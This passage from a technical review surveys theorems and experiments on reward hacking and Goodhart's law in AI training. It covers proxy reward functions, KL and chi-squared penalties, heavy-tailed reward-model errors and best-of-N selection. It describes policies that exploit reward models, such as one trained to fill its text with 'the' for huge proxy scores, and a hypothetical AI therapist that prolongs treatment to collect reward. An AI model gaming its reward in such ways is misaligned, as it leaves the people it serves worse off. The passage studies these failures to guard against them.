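A simple example confirms that last worry. Suppose there is a single choice among a million outcomes, with V spread evenly from 0 to 1, and U equals V except at one outcome, where V = 0 and U = 10. The angle between U and V is about 2°, yet the outcome with the highest U is one of the worst. A small angle is another kind of average closeness, so it doesn't make a proxy safe to maximise, and a developer can use it only to decide when to stop optimising.

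Using the guarantee also requires estimating θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest doing this from the amount of training data or from expensive expert judgements. But labels from the training distribution aren't enough to estimate the angle over all states without an assumption about how U generalises, and if the estimate is too low, the guarantee no longer holds. The author who replied to Wentworth thought the results were most useful for a training process that keeps measuring the distance as the policy changes.

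Some commenters also doubted the rule's practical value. One expected it to stop too early to be useful. In their example, a game character rewarded for moving right would have to stop before the first pit, in case the true objective was to fall in. Another replied that a limit on the angle rules out an objective so opposed to the proxy. Either could be right, depending on how tight the limit is.

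### Correlation under a reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues start from closeness on the behaviour of a particular policy, which is much nearer to what developers have. They call U a proxy for V if the two have a positive correlation, r, over the states and actions that a base policy visits. Ordinary training can produce a high correlation. If the mean squared error on the base policy's behaviour is at most 1% of the variance of V there, then r is at least 0.99.

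Their theorem says how far this closeness extends. Measure changes in U and V in standard deviations under the base policy. For any policy that never does anything the base policy never does,

gain in V ≥ (1/r) × [gain in U − √((1 − r²) · χ²)],

where χ² is the divergence between what the new policy does and what the base policy does.

To prove the theorem, let U and V be rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, and let D = U − rV, the part of the proxy that V doesn't account for. Under the base policy, D has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can raise the mean of any quantity by at most the square root of the product of its variance and χ². The mean of D under the new policy is therefore at most √((1 − r²) · χ²), and rearranging gives the theorem.

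Suppose r = 0.9 and a new policy raises U by 0.8 standard deviations with a χ² of 1. The penalty term is 0.44, so V must rise by at least 0.40. If χ² were 100, U would have to rise by more than 4.4 standard deviations for the theorem to guarantee any improvement in V. Better reward models help less than one might expect, since raising r from 0.9 to 0.99 only cuts the penalty term from 0.44 to 0.14 at a χ² of 1.

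*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* tightens the bound by finding the worst objective that has the given correlation with U. In the example, this raises the guaranteed gain from 0.40 to 0.46. The guarantee doesn't cover cases that the base policy never visits, where the worst-case objective can be arbitrarily bad. This is dxu's picture, stated as a limit on what the evidence implies.

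The theorem suggests maximising U minus λ√χ², with λ = √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of U. The bad answer from the KL example shows what this changes. It had a probability of one in a million, and a score 1.84 above the others was enough to take over the policy when β = 0.1. With λ = 0.1, its score would have to be 100 above the others. An error that large would raise the root-mean-square error on the base policy's answers to about 0.1, so a developer who measured that error accurately would notice. (A small test set would still probably miss it.)

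Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments. For RLHF, they trained a small language model against a small reward model and used a much larger reward model as V. The base policy scored 16.37 under the larger model. Training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best χ² penalty to 16.94. The difference between the two penalties' scores is smaller than the spread between KL runs, so this is weak evidence for preferring χ² in a chatbot. Both scores also come from the best strength of each penalty, which a developer who couldn't see V would have to guess.

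A second change, penalising the situations a policy reaches as well as the actions it takes, made more difference. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, the proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy could give slightly less insulin at each step, which hardly changed its actions but let the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range. The base policy scored −72.6 (in thousands). A χ² penalty on actions alone gave −74.8, and a χ² penalty on states and actions gave −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on V itself. A KL penalty on states and actions gave −48.9.

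Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that, in general, no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee an improvement. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer to a prompt, but Laidlaw and colleagues expected the difference to matter for language-model agents that act over many turns or use tools.

In some environments, a policy exists that improves both U and V, but no policy raises the lower bound above zero. The safe choice is then to stay with the base policy, which avoids disaster but makes no progress. A stronger guarantee would need information about V in places the base policy rarely goes.

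### A small change of direction that gives the worst policy

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example that seems to contradict the 2ε argument. It has three states: the *common state*, with reward 0, the *instrumental goal*, with reward −1, and the *terminal goal*, with a large reward M. In the first two states, the agent can move or stay, and it can stay indefinitely. Moving from the common state takes it to the instrumental goal with a small probability p and otherwise fails. Moving from the instrumental goal takes it to the terminal goal, and from the terminal goal it always returns to the common state. V is the agent's average reward per step.

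With M = 20 and p = 0.01, an agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. It earns 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step, the best possible rate. The worst policy goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, earning −1 per step.

Now let U equal V except at the instrumental goal, where the reward is 1 instead of −1. A reward of 1 is still a twentieth of the reward at the terminal goal.

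| Policy | Average under U | Average under V |
|---|---|---|
| Always move | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Stay at the instrumental goal | 1 | −1 |

Maximising U produces the worst policy under V, even though the two reward functions are only about 5° apart as directions in the space of state frequencies.

The 2ε bound survives. U is wrong by 2 at one state and by 0 at the others. Subtracting 1 from U everywhere changes no decision and makes every error either 1 or −1, so ε = 1 and the bound permits a loss of 2. The actual loss is 1.19. (No factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because V is an average per step.)

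The agent can collect the reward of 20 at most about once every 102 steps, and all possible average rewards under V lie between −1 and 0.19. An error of 2 is larger than that whole range. If U had overrated the instrumental goal by less than about 1.2, the agent would have kept moving. To count as small, a uniform error has to be small compared with the differences between policies' average rewards, and comparing it with the largest available reward can be misleading.

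The example also shows that a high correlation can guarantee little. Over the states that the always-moving policy visits, U and V have a correlation of 0.995. But staying at the instrumental goal raises that state's frequency from 1 in 102 to 1, which gives a χ² of 101. With these numbers, the theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues gives a maximum loss of 1.19, which is almost exactly the actual loss. Their penalty would have prevented this loss, because abandoning the moving policy gains 0.79 under U but incurs a penalty of 1.98.

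Marklund and colleagues chose this error because they think reward models are prone to it. A state's *value* is the future reward it leads to, as opposed to the reward received in the state itself. The instrumental goal has a very low reward but a high value. They say that a proxy conflates the two if it is a weighted average of reward and value, apart from its scale and zero point. However small the weight on value, maximising the proxy gives the worst policy once M is large enough and p small enough. With M = 20 and p = 0.01, a weight of just over 6% is enough. This too is compatible with the 2ε bound, because the value of the instrumental goal grows with M, so a fixed weight on value produces an error that also grows with M.

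Marklund and colleagues expect trouble wherever the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and some valuable but unrewarding state is easy to revisit. Their hypothetical case is an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer, until the patient recovers and leaves. If the reward model has learned to reward the one-minute exercise, repeating it forever scores better than curing the patient, because a cure ends the treatment. The theorem covers only the three-state world, and they acknowledge that real reward models are unlikely to fit their definition of conflation exactly.

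More data would not necessarily help. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people compare single steps and prefer the one that leads to the more valuable state, while the training method assumes that they care only about the rewards collected so far. With unlimited comparisons connecting every state, the learned reward function is then the value function plus a constant. In the three-state world with p = 0.01, maximising this learned reward gives the worst policy whenever M is above about 1.01. Every guarantee above concerns error relative to V. That error is large here, even though the training data cover every state and the reward model predicts people's choices perfectly. A developer would not see it, because developers measure error against people's choices.

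## Theory: the proxy as the objective plus noise

A guarantee based on the size of the proxy's error requires that error to be small, at least on average. Modeling the proxy as the intended objective V plus noise X allows the error to be very large on some outputs. Guarantees under this model depend instead on how X varies with V and how quickly extreme errors become rare.

### Normal variables

Suppose V and X have mean zero and are jointly normal, meaning that every weighted sum of them is also normal. Let σ_V² and σ_X² be their variances and c their covariance. We want to find the expected V of an output that scores u.

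Subtract kU from V, with k chosen so that the remainder V − kU has no correlation with U. This requires k = cov(U, V)/var(U). Jointly normal variables without correlation are independent, so the remainder averages zero whatever U is, and the expected V is ku. Because U = V + X, cov(U, V) is σ_V² + c and var(U) is σ_V² + σ_X² + 2c. Therefore

E[V | U = u] = u · (σ_V² + c) / (σ_V² + σ_X² + 2c).

When c = 0 and the variances are equal, the fraction is 1/2, so half of the selected score is real. If U and V are unrelated and each has variance 1, then X has variance 2 and c = −1, so the fraction is 0 and none of the selected score is real.

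The same formula covers both cases, and the value of c determines which one applies. The table fixes the variance of V at 1 and the variance of X at 2, and changes only the covariance.

| Covariance of X and V | V gained per point of U |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0.33 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 |
| −1 | 0 |
| −1.2 | −0.33 |

In the last row, higher-scoring outputs are worse on average. This can't happen if X varies less than V, because c is never below −σ_V·σ_X, so the numerator stays positive.

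A developer who measures c on the training distribution can't assume it stays the same elsewhere. For example, people may care about a trait that never varied in the training data. With the variances given for that case, V rises by 0.8 per point of U in training but by only 0.2 once the trait varies.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove a version of the formula for selection above a threshold. They conclude that when V and X are both light-tailed, dependence between them doesn't change the nature of Goodhart's law, since V still rises without limit. But their theorem assumes that V has a larger variance than X. It therefore doesn't cover the case dxu had in mind, where the proxy and the objective V are unrelated, because the variance of their difference X is then the sum of their variances.

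Majka and El-Mhamdi also prove that as the threshold rises, the correlation between U and V *among the selected outputs* falls to zero, even though their average V keeps rising. They call this the benign Goodhart's law. For example, if V and X are independent with variance 1, U and V have a correlation of 0.71 over all outputs. Among outputs with U above 10, the correlation is about 0.13, yet the average V is about 5. A reward model may therefore be useful for finding the best outputs even if it can barely rank them against one another.

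### Independent errors and their tails

Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas studied the case where V and X are independent but not necessarily normally distributed. They modelled optimisation as picking at random among outputs with U above a threshold t, then let t grow. Their 2023 technical appendix, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, gives the proofs.

The results depend on how selection reweights outputs of different quality. An output with V = v passes the threshold t if its error X is at least t − v, so selection multiplies the frequency of such outputs by P(X ≥ t − v). An output that is one point better can pass with an error one point smaller, and how much this raises its chance of passing depends on the tail of X.

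Suppose an output is selected only if its proxy score, which is its true value plus an error X, is at least t = 10. An output with true value 1 needs an error of at least 9, while an output with true value 0 needs an error of at least 10. If X is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the smaller error is about 15,000 times as likely, so selection strongly favours the better output. If P(X ≥ x) instead falls as 1/x³, it is only 1.37 times as likely. Under this second distribution, raising t to 100 shrinks the advantage of one extra point of true value to 3%, and selection hardly distinguishes good outputs from mediocre ones.

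The theorem on unlimited gains assumes that

- P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) goes to 0 as t grows, and
- V has a finite mean and no upper limit.

The expected V of the selected outputs then grows without limit. A normally distributed or bounded error meets the condition on X, and V can have any kind of tail.

The theorem on vanishing gains assumes that

- V has a finite mean,
- X is subexponential, meaning that P(X₁ + X₂ > x)/P(X > x) goes to 2 for two independent draws X₁ and X₂, and
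- t^p · P(V > t)/P(X > t) goes to 0 for some p above 1.

The expected V of the selected outputs then returns to its average over all outputs. Being subexponential is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed. It means that when two errors have a huge sum, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it. The last condition requires V's tail to be lighter than X's by somewhat more than a factor of t.

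For example, let V be normal with variance 1 and let the tail of X fall as 1/x³. The expected V of the selected outputs rises under light selection and then falls back, to about 0.3 at t = 10 and 0.03 at t = 100.

An exponential tail falls between the two theorems. If P(X ≥ x) = e^(−x), one extra point of V makes an output e times as likely to pass, whatever the threshold. With V normal as before, the expected V of passing outputs levels off at 1 as the threshold rises. The exponential counts as light-tailed in the usual sense, so a light tail is not quite enough for unlimited gains.

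The difference also shows in how two independent variables are most likely to reach a total of 10. For two standard normal variables, the joint density is proportional to e^(−25) at 5 + 5 and e^(−50) at 10 + 0, so a high total usually contains a good deal of both. If each density instead falls as e^(−√x), the joint density is proportional to about e^(−4.5) at 5 + 5 and e^(−3.2) at 10 + 0. A high total then comes almost entirely from one variable, and under very hard selection that is the one with the heavier tail. If V's tail is heavier than X's by enough, the theorem applies with the roles reversed, and selection increases V and leaves the average error unchanged.

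El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) reached a similar result in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where optimising the measure too far is useless, from a strong one, where it is harmful, and prove that the tail of the error distribution determines which one applies.

### Why heavy tails defeat a KL penalty

Developers usually train with a KL penalty and rarely select above a threshold. Kwa and colleagues extended the analysis to KL-penalized training in 2024.

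The best policy under the penalty multiplies the starting probability of each output by e^(U/β), up to a constant. Since U = V + X, this factor equals e^(V/β) · e^(X/β). If V and X are independent, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of V, which shifts exactly as it would with a perfect reward model. If V has no upper limit, its average therefore rises without limit as β falls. This argument requires the average of e^(X/β) to be finite for every β, so the tail of X must fall faster than any exponential.

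The error still reduces the gain in V, because part of the KL divergence goes into raising the error. If U and V are normally distributed, a policy with KL divergence D raises V by √(2D) standard deviations times the correlation between U and V. At D = 10, V rises by 4.5 standard deviations with a perfect reward model and by 3.2 with one whose correlation is 0.71.

With a heavy-tailed error, the average of e^(X/β) is infinite for every β, and no best policy exists. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed distribution, there is another distribution with an arbitrarily large mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original. Their construction barely changes most of the distribution, but raises the probability of scores above some very high level t to a value proportional to 1/t.

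Suppose the probability that an output scores above x is 1/x³, for x ≥ 1. Here are two ways to raise the average score by about 15.

| | Boost scores above 1,000 | Boost scores above 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion billion |
| Probability after | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| KL divergence | 0.15 | 0.0003 |
| χ² divergence | 100,000 | 100 million |

The second way achieves the same score with a five-hundredth of the KL divergence. The KL divergence is the new probability of the rare outputs times the logarithm of how much more likely they became, and that logarithm grows too slowly to offset the smaller probability. If the scores were normal with variance 1, raising the probability of scores above 1,000 to 1 in 100 would require a KL divergence of about 5,000.

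A tiny KL divergence allows only a small change in V. If V is normal, a divergence of 0.0003 can move its average by at most about 0.02 standard deviations. The policy's proxy score can therefore be arbitrarily high while its true score stays almost equal to the starting model's. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". This half of their theory doesn't assume that V and X are independent.

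The result also applies to language models because the score depends only on the finished text and the only randomness comes from sampling tokens. A policy can therefore make every text scoring above t more likely by the same factor.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed β, the score and the KL divergence will more likely both grow, which might let V grow too. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did by adjusting β. In Kwa and colleagues' informal model, the policy can vary the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the reward model, and how extreme those exploits are. Once the exploits dominate the score, the policy scores higher if it gives up quality and uses the divergence for more extreme exploits.

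Kwa and colleagues produced the effect deliberately in a small language model. An existing reward model served as V, and the proxy was V plus a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often the word "the" appeared. Training aimed at a KL divergence of 0.5. Midway through, the model wrote reasonable text with a few too many instances of "the". By the end, it wrote little besides "the", and the proxy score had passed a billion. They point out that clipping the rewards would have prevented this.

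A policy that misbehaves once in 100,000 answers looks almost identical to the starting model. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, the 2024 forum post that introduced the result, originally said it was impossible to tell the two apart by their behaviour. A commenter objected that training can only reinforce extreme outputs that it comes across, and that scores large enough to change the policy would be easy to spot as outliers. Kwa accepted this and changed "impossible" to "difficult". The remaining worry was future training methods whose rewards people can't inspect. The objection seems right for present methods, at least where somebody monitors the scores.

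Bounding the score also removes the problem, but it can have drawbacks. A stock-trading agent, for example, should care about rare, huge gains and losses, and a capped reward would train it to ignore them. Another remedy is to change the penalty. The χ² divergence that Laidlaw and colleagues recommend would stop this policy because, as the table shows, the boost with the smaller KL divergence has the larger χ² divergence. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) generalises this to the Rényi divergences, in which a number α sets how heavily large probability ratios count. The KL divergence is the limit as α approaches 1, and α = 2 gives log(1 + χ²).

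They prove that for any α above 1, limiting the Rényi divergence of order α also limits how far the proxy score can rise. The proof covers heavy tails that fall like e^(−x^θ), with θ between 0 and 1, but not power laws such as 1/x³. A tight Rényi penalty keeps a policy from inflating its score without bound, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the policy gets better at the intended objective.

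### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. (Strictly speaking, texts of limited length have a highest score, so no reward model is heavy-tailed over them. The practical question is whether scores follow a heavy-tailed pattern up to large values.)

They scored 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens with both models. The smaller model's scores looked normal. Starling's had a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, but the tests were inconclusive about whether it was heavy in the strict sense. On 16,000 texts that a chatbot had continued from five random tokens, Starling's scores looked roughly normal. These texts are more relevant because developers don't start from a model that writes random tokens.

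Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for high-scoring strings with a method designed for attacking chatbots. A policy that produced the best string they found 1% of the time would raise its average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.4. Keeping only the top 1 in 630,000 of the chatbot's ordinary answers would raise the score far more for the same divergence. Catastrophic Goodhart requires outputs whose scores are high enough to offset their improbability, and this string's score was much too low.

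Kwa and colleagues concluded that both models were consistent with light tails, and inferred that the errors are probably light-tailed too. They mention in a footnote that this inference could fail, because V and X could both be heavy-tailed and cancel out in U. They consider this unusual, but on the separate-function picture it would be normal. If U has nothing to do with V, then X = U − V contains all of −V, including its tail. The measurements are good evidence against the failure in which rare, enormous scores overwhelm the KL penalty, but they provide almost no evidence about whether X depends on V.

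In more recent work, Zhang and colleagues agree that open reward models usually look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But they also trained a small language model to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model, which received the tokens of each answer without the prompt. Under a KL penalty, the attacker's scores developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and a separate reward model's scores for the same answers rose and then fell. With a Rényi penalty at α = 4, the tail was lighter and the separate model's scores levelled off instead of falling. The set-up is artificial, and the theorem concerns the tail under the starting model, not under a policy that has already learned to attack. Still, the experiment shows that a light tail on ordinary text can become heavier when a policy is trained to exploit the reward model.

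The weight of the tail also depends on the scale of the score. In other experiments, Zhang and colleagues raised the size of each reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign. This preserves the ranking of answers but makes a light tail heavy. Under a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model now rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties with α from 2 to 10, it mostly rose and levelled off.

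Such a change would not affect best-of-N sampling, which uses only the ranking of outputs. For example, if V is normal and U = V³, both U and the error X are heavy-tailed, but the output with the highest U always has the highest V. The theorem about selection doesn't apply here because X depends entirely on V. The theorem about KL penalties does apply, and some policies achieve a huge gain in U with hardly any gain in V. A heavy tail is therefore enough to undermine the KL penalty, but it harms selection only if the extreme errors fall on outputs that aren't especially good.

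### The dispute over independence

Light-tailed errors are harmless in this theory only if they are independent of V, and most of the criticism was about that assumption. The reviewer who objected that manipulative research proposals don't produce random errors also gave the example of smiles on human-looking faces, which usually indicate happy people but wouldn't in a world with far more lifelike dummies than humans.

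Another critic argued that additive, independent errors are a natural approximation in a complex system under small disturbances, because effects roughly add up and many separate causes contribute. Strong optimisation is not a small disturbance, so the assumption would be least plausible where it is needed, in the cases the theorems cover. The reply was that the theorems don't require normal distributions, but that independence is a strong assumption.

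Kwa defended the assumption that X and V are independent as a reasonable toy model. He argued that whatever causes an extremely high X, such as a trick that gets a person to type a very large number into the rating box, probably has little effect on V in either direction. This may hold for that trick, but it is less convincing for ordinary persuasion. An answer that devotes its length to flattery and a confident tone has less room for substance, which makes the dependence between X and V negative.

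By 2024 Kwa partly agreed with the critics. In the comments on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, he expected real errors to be both heavy-tailed and dependent on V, so the result would be determined mostly by how good the outputs with extreme errors are. He didn't think a random outcome whose value people had overestimated by 10 trillion points sounded especially good. Another commenter concluded that without independence the theory predicts almost nothing. This is a fair description of the theorems on selection but too pessimistic overall, because the KL result still holds without independence.

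The measurements add to the case against independent errors. In earlier experiments at OpenAI, the true score fell when a policy optimised a small reward model too far. Kwa and colleagues found light tails in open reward models, and they had proved that light-tailed, independent errors don't produce such a fall. Their preferred explanation is that the errors are dependent, because policies that seek out high error may also pick up features that people dislike. They allow that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy tails, or that a better search might have found heavy tails in the open models.

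Another complaint was about the word "catastrophic", since a policy that ends up with its starting V has done no damage. One reader imagined an AI company concluding from the theorems that optimisation is harmless even in the worst case. Defenders replied that the term echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network loses an old skill while learning a new one. They added that the theorems' assumption of independence rules out anything worse than the starting average. For a very capable system, that average might already be terrible.

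#### Unbiased errors

The counterexample in which only outputs with V between −1 and 1 have errors shows that unbiasedness can't replace independence, because the expected V stops rising. Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0. Their point stands, but the limit is 1, because among the outputs with errors, those with the highest V need the smallest error to reach a given proxy score.

*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* contains a more damaging construction, in which V falls without limit even though the evaluator is unbiased. In a simple version, V is normal with variance 1 and the reward model is exactly right whenever V is positive. When V is negative, the error X is V⁴ or −V⁴ with equal probability. The error averages zero at every V, and at any given V it takes at most two values, so it has no heavy tail there.

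Suppose we select only outputs that score at least 78. An accurately scored output would need a V of 78 to pass, which never happens in practice. But an output with a V of −3 and a positive error passes, because it scores 81 − 3 = 78. About 1 in 1,500 outputs passes, and all of them have a V of −3 or lower. A higher threshold selects even worse outputs. Limiting the error's variance to 1 at every V doesn't prevent this, because the reward model can still overrate bad outputs by just as much, only less often.

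Unbiasedness isn't enough to make selection work, because it concerns the average error at each level of quality, while selection responds only to the largest positive errors. A more useful condition is that P(U ≥ t | V = v) never falls as v rises, meaning that better outputs are at least as likely as worse ones to reach the threshold t. Selecting for U ≥ t then can't lower the expected V. The condition holds whenever the noise is independent of V, and also under many kinds of dependence. It fails in the example because at t = 78 an output with V = −3 has a 50% chance of passing, while one with V = 3 has no chance.

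### Errors that depend on quality

Later work has found that once errors depend on V, the weight of their tail is no longer a reliable guide to how selection affects V. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which V is always positive and averages 1, and the typical error is inversely proportional to V. An output with V = 0.01 has an average error of 101. Selecting for U above a high threshold m gives an average V of about 1/m, which falls toward zero as m rises. If the error X is given a lighter tail, with P(X > x) falling as 1/x² instead of 1/x, the average V falls faster, as 1/m². V falls in both versions because large errors are linked to low V, and that link is tighter in the lighter-tailed version.

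*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) studies a form of dependence that appears in real reward models. It assumes that answers are either right (V = 1) or wrong (V = 0), and that scores are normally distributed within each group. If both groups have the same spread and right answers score higher on average, the accuracy of best-of-N sampling approaches 100% as N grows. If the scores of wrong answers have a larger spread, accuracy approaches 0%, however much higher right answers score on average.

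Suppose right answers have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. A right answer is seven times as likely as a wrong one to score above 3. At a score of 6 the two are equally likely, and a wrong answer is about 770 times as likely to score above 9. Yano and colleagues estimate the N at which the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one as

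N* = exp((μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2(σ_wrong − σ_right)²)),

where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations. Here that is e⁸, or about 3,000. The estimate is very sensitive to the spreads: with a standard deviation of 1.25 for wrong answers, N* would be about 80 trillion, and nobody would ever notice the problem.

This is the mechanism behind the counterexample to unbiasedness. If a reward model scores right answers more consistently than wrong ones, fewer right answers get high scores by chance, so hard selection ends up picking wrong answers with lucky high scores, even when the errors are normal. A good result at N = 16 is therefore weak evidence about N = 10,000, because the result depends mainly on the difference in means at small N and on the spreads at large N.

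Yano and colleagues tested this pattern on 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model, mostly in mathematics and programming. They used 10,000 answers for each combination and scored them with six leading reward models. Right answers had higher average scores, and wrong answers often had higher variance, though one of the six models was mostly an exception. As N grew, accuracy rose and then fell in some settings and kept improving in others. They also tested a rule that estimates the score distributions of right and wrong answers from the scores alone and stops sampling near the predicted N*. With the reward model that had the most problems where accuracy eventually fell, the rule beat ordinary best-of-N on those problems.

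These measurements show how error and quality depend on each other, which the tail measurements of Kwa and colleagues couldn't show. They cover only tasks with checkable answers, where V has two values, and only answers that the language models produced without training against the reward model. Even under these conditions, error and quality are dependent often enough to change the outcome.

The risk also varies by prompt. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) treats the upper tail of the proxy score as a property of each prompt. It uses scores with a fixed maximum, and calls a tail heavy if many answers score close to that maximum and light if such answers are exponentially rare. A single tail estimate for a reward model, pooled over thousands of prompts, can therefore hide the prompts on which hard selection is dangerous.

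## Theory: proxies that lack information about what matters

Leaving a feature out of a proxy is often harmless. If the feature varies independently of what the proxy rewards, selecting for a high score leaves it at its usual average. The omission does harm when the feature competes with those the proxy rewards. For example, a summary has limited space, so a reward model that rewards vivid detail but not accuracy can favor summaries in which vivid detail displaces accurate information.

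### Ignored features under a resource limit

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models how features of the world compete for limited resources. A state of the world is a list of features, and the intended objective V rises with every feature. The proxy U depends on only some of the features and rises with each of those. Because resources are limited, a cost function that also rises with every feature determines which states are feasible. Each feature has a lowest possible value. An optimiser moves the world through feasible states until U is as high as possible.

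They prove that if this process settles on a state, every ignored feature is at its minimum there. Suppose an ignored feature were still above its minimum. Lowering it a little would free resources without changing U, and spending them on a feature that U counts would raise U. So U could not have been at its maximum.

Their example is a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. V is the sum of these four quantities, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. Suppose that none of the four can fall below zero and that U is revenue plus engagement quality. The table shows three states along one possible path.

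| Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | U | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

V rises at first and then falls below its starting value, although U measures its two features perfectly. The error X = U − V goes from −14 to −10 to 0, so it is zero in the worst of the three states, where the features U omits contribute nothing to V. V ends lower than it started because X rises by 14 while U rises by only 12.1.

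The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), uses a simpler case with two features, x and y, which might stand for happiness and beauty. V is x + y, the proxy is x alone, neither feature can fall below zero, and the resource limit is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

Each extra unit of a feature doubles the resources that feature requires. The best feasible state has x = y ≈ 3.32, which gives a V of about 6.64. Maximising x instead pushes y to zero and x to log₂ 19, so x and V both end at about 4.25. This makes the world worse if it starts at (3, 3), where V is 6, but slightly better if it starts at (2, 2), where V is 4.

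The model doesn't specify the path between start and finish. If x rises as far as it can before y starts to fall, the world that started at (2, 2) passes through (4, 2), where V is 6, and then loses most of that gain. At (4, 2), a small decrease in y allows an increase in x only a quarter as large, and by the end the increase is only a nineteenth as large.

How bad this gets depends on how far the ignored feature can fall. If y could go down to −10, the optimiser would lower it that far to gain an extra 0.07 of x, and V would end at −5.7. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that, for any given level, V ends below it if some ignored feature can go low enough. This guarantee holds exactly when, for every level v, the states that satisfy the resource constraint and have V of at least v form a compact set, ignoring the features' lower limits. (A compact set is closed and bounded,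 so moving far enough in any direction leads out of it.) This condition tends to hold when every feature has diminishing returns or takes increasing amounts of resources to raise further.

Without them, ignoring a feature can be harmless. Neth gives the example of the constraint x + y ≤ 5, with V = x + 2y and y as the proxy. A unit of y is always worth twice the unit of x that it displaces, so maximising y also maximises V.

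### Neth's objections and replacement conditions

Neth thinks compactness is the wrong condition. It is too weak, because it doesn't show that optimising the proxy does harm in the actual world. The case that starts at (2, 2) satisfies it, and V still ends higher than it began, because y can't go below zero. It is also too strong, because it rules out any V with a lower limit. Suppose we replace x + y with 1/(1 + e^(−(x + y))), which always lies between 0 and 1. This ranks states as before, and optimising x still takes the world from (3, 3) to a worse state, but the compactness condition fails.

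Neth proposes two conditions instead:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every feasible state with the highest possible V, some ignored feature is above its minimum.
- *Actual Balance*: some ignored feature is above its minimum today, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than today.

Maximising the proxy never gives the best result under Minimal Balance, and it ends up worse than doing nothing under Actual Balance. Both conditions hold for the world that starts at (3, 3), but only Minimal Balance holds for the one that starts at (2, 2). Actual Balance requires V only to order the states, and Minimal Balance requires it only to identify the set of best states, so neither needs an exact numerical scale.

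These conditions repair the argument, but the argument now depends mostly on them. Actual Balance assumes that the world would be worse than it is now if the ignored features were at their minimum, so the conclusion follows immediately once optimisation drives them there. Judging whether Actual Balance is true requires knowledge of the particular case. Neth supports it with the idea that the world is already somewhat well-rounded, and that people who can't measure everything should hesitate to change it radically. That is plausible for a research department that counts papers and ignores their significance, but less so where the starting point is poor, as it might be for a language model with no training as an assistant.

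One referee made a similar complaint about the original model in the published reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, writing that the assumptions of strict increase were "doing a lot of work". In the referee's paraphrase of the theorem on unlimited harm, moving arbitrarily far does arbitrary damage unless there is a way to move that far without such damage.

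### Proxies that count everything, but wrongly

A reward model for a chatbot takes the whole answer as input, so it need not ignore any feature completely, but it may give some features too little weight. Neth acknowledges that the theoretical model leaves out proxies of this kind. We can test one by changing the proxy in the two-feature example from x to x + wy, where w is the weight on y.

| Weight on y | Final x | Final y | Final V |
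|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| 0.1 | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
| 0.5 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 1 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |

The loss from giving y half its proper weight is only 0.17. In this example, leaving y out entirely is much worse than moderately underweighting it, which is encouraging for reward models that pick up at least some signal about everything that matters. This doesn't help when raters can't see something at all, such as a hidden flaw in a piece of code.

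The three-state example by Marklund and colleagues showed that a proxy can include every feature and still be unsafe. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) took up Neth's point and looked for catastrophic proxies that depend on every feature. They also studied proxies that are wrong about a small share of states. In one example, an AI controls two switches at a railway junction. V is 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if only one turns, depending on which, and 0 if both turn and crash. If a proxy agrees with V on the three states without a crash but gives the crash a score of 1, a strong optimiser will cause the crash.

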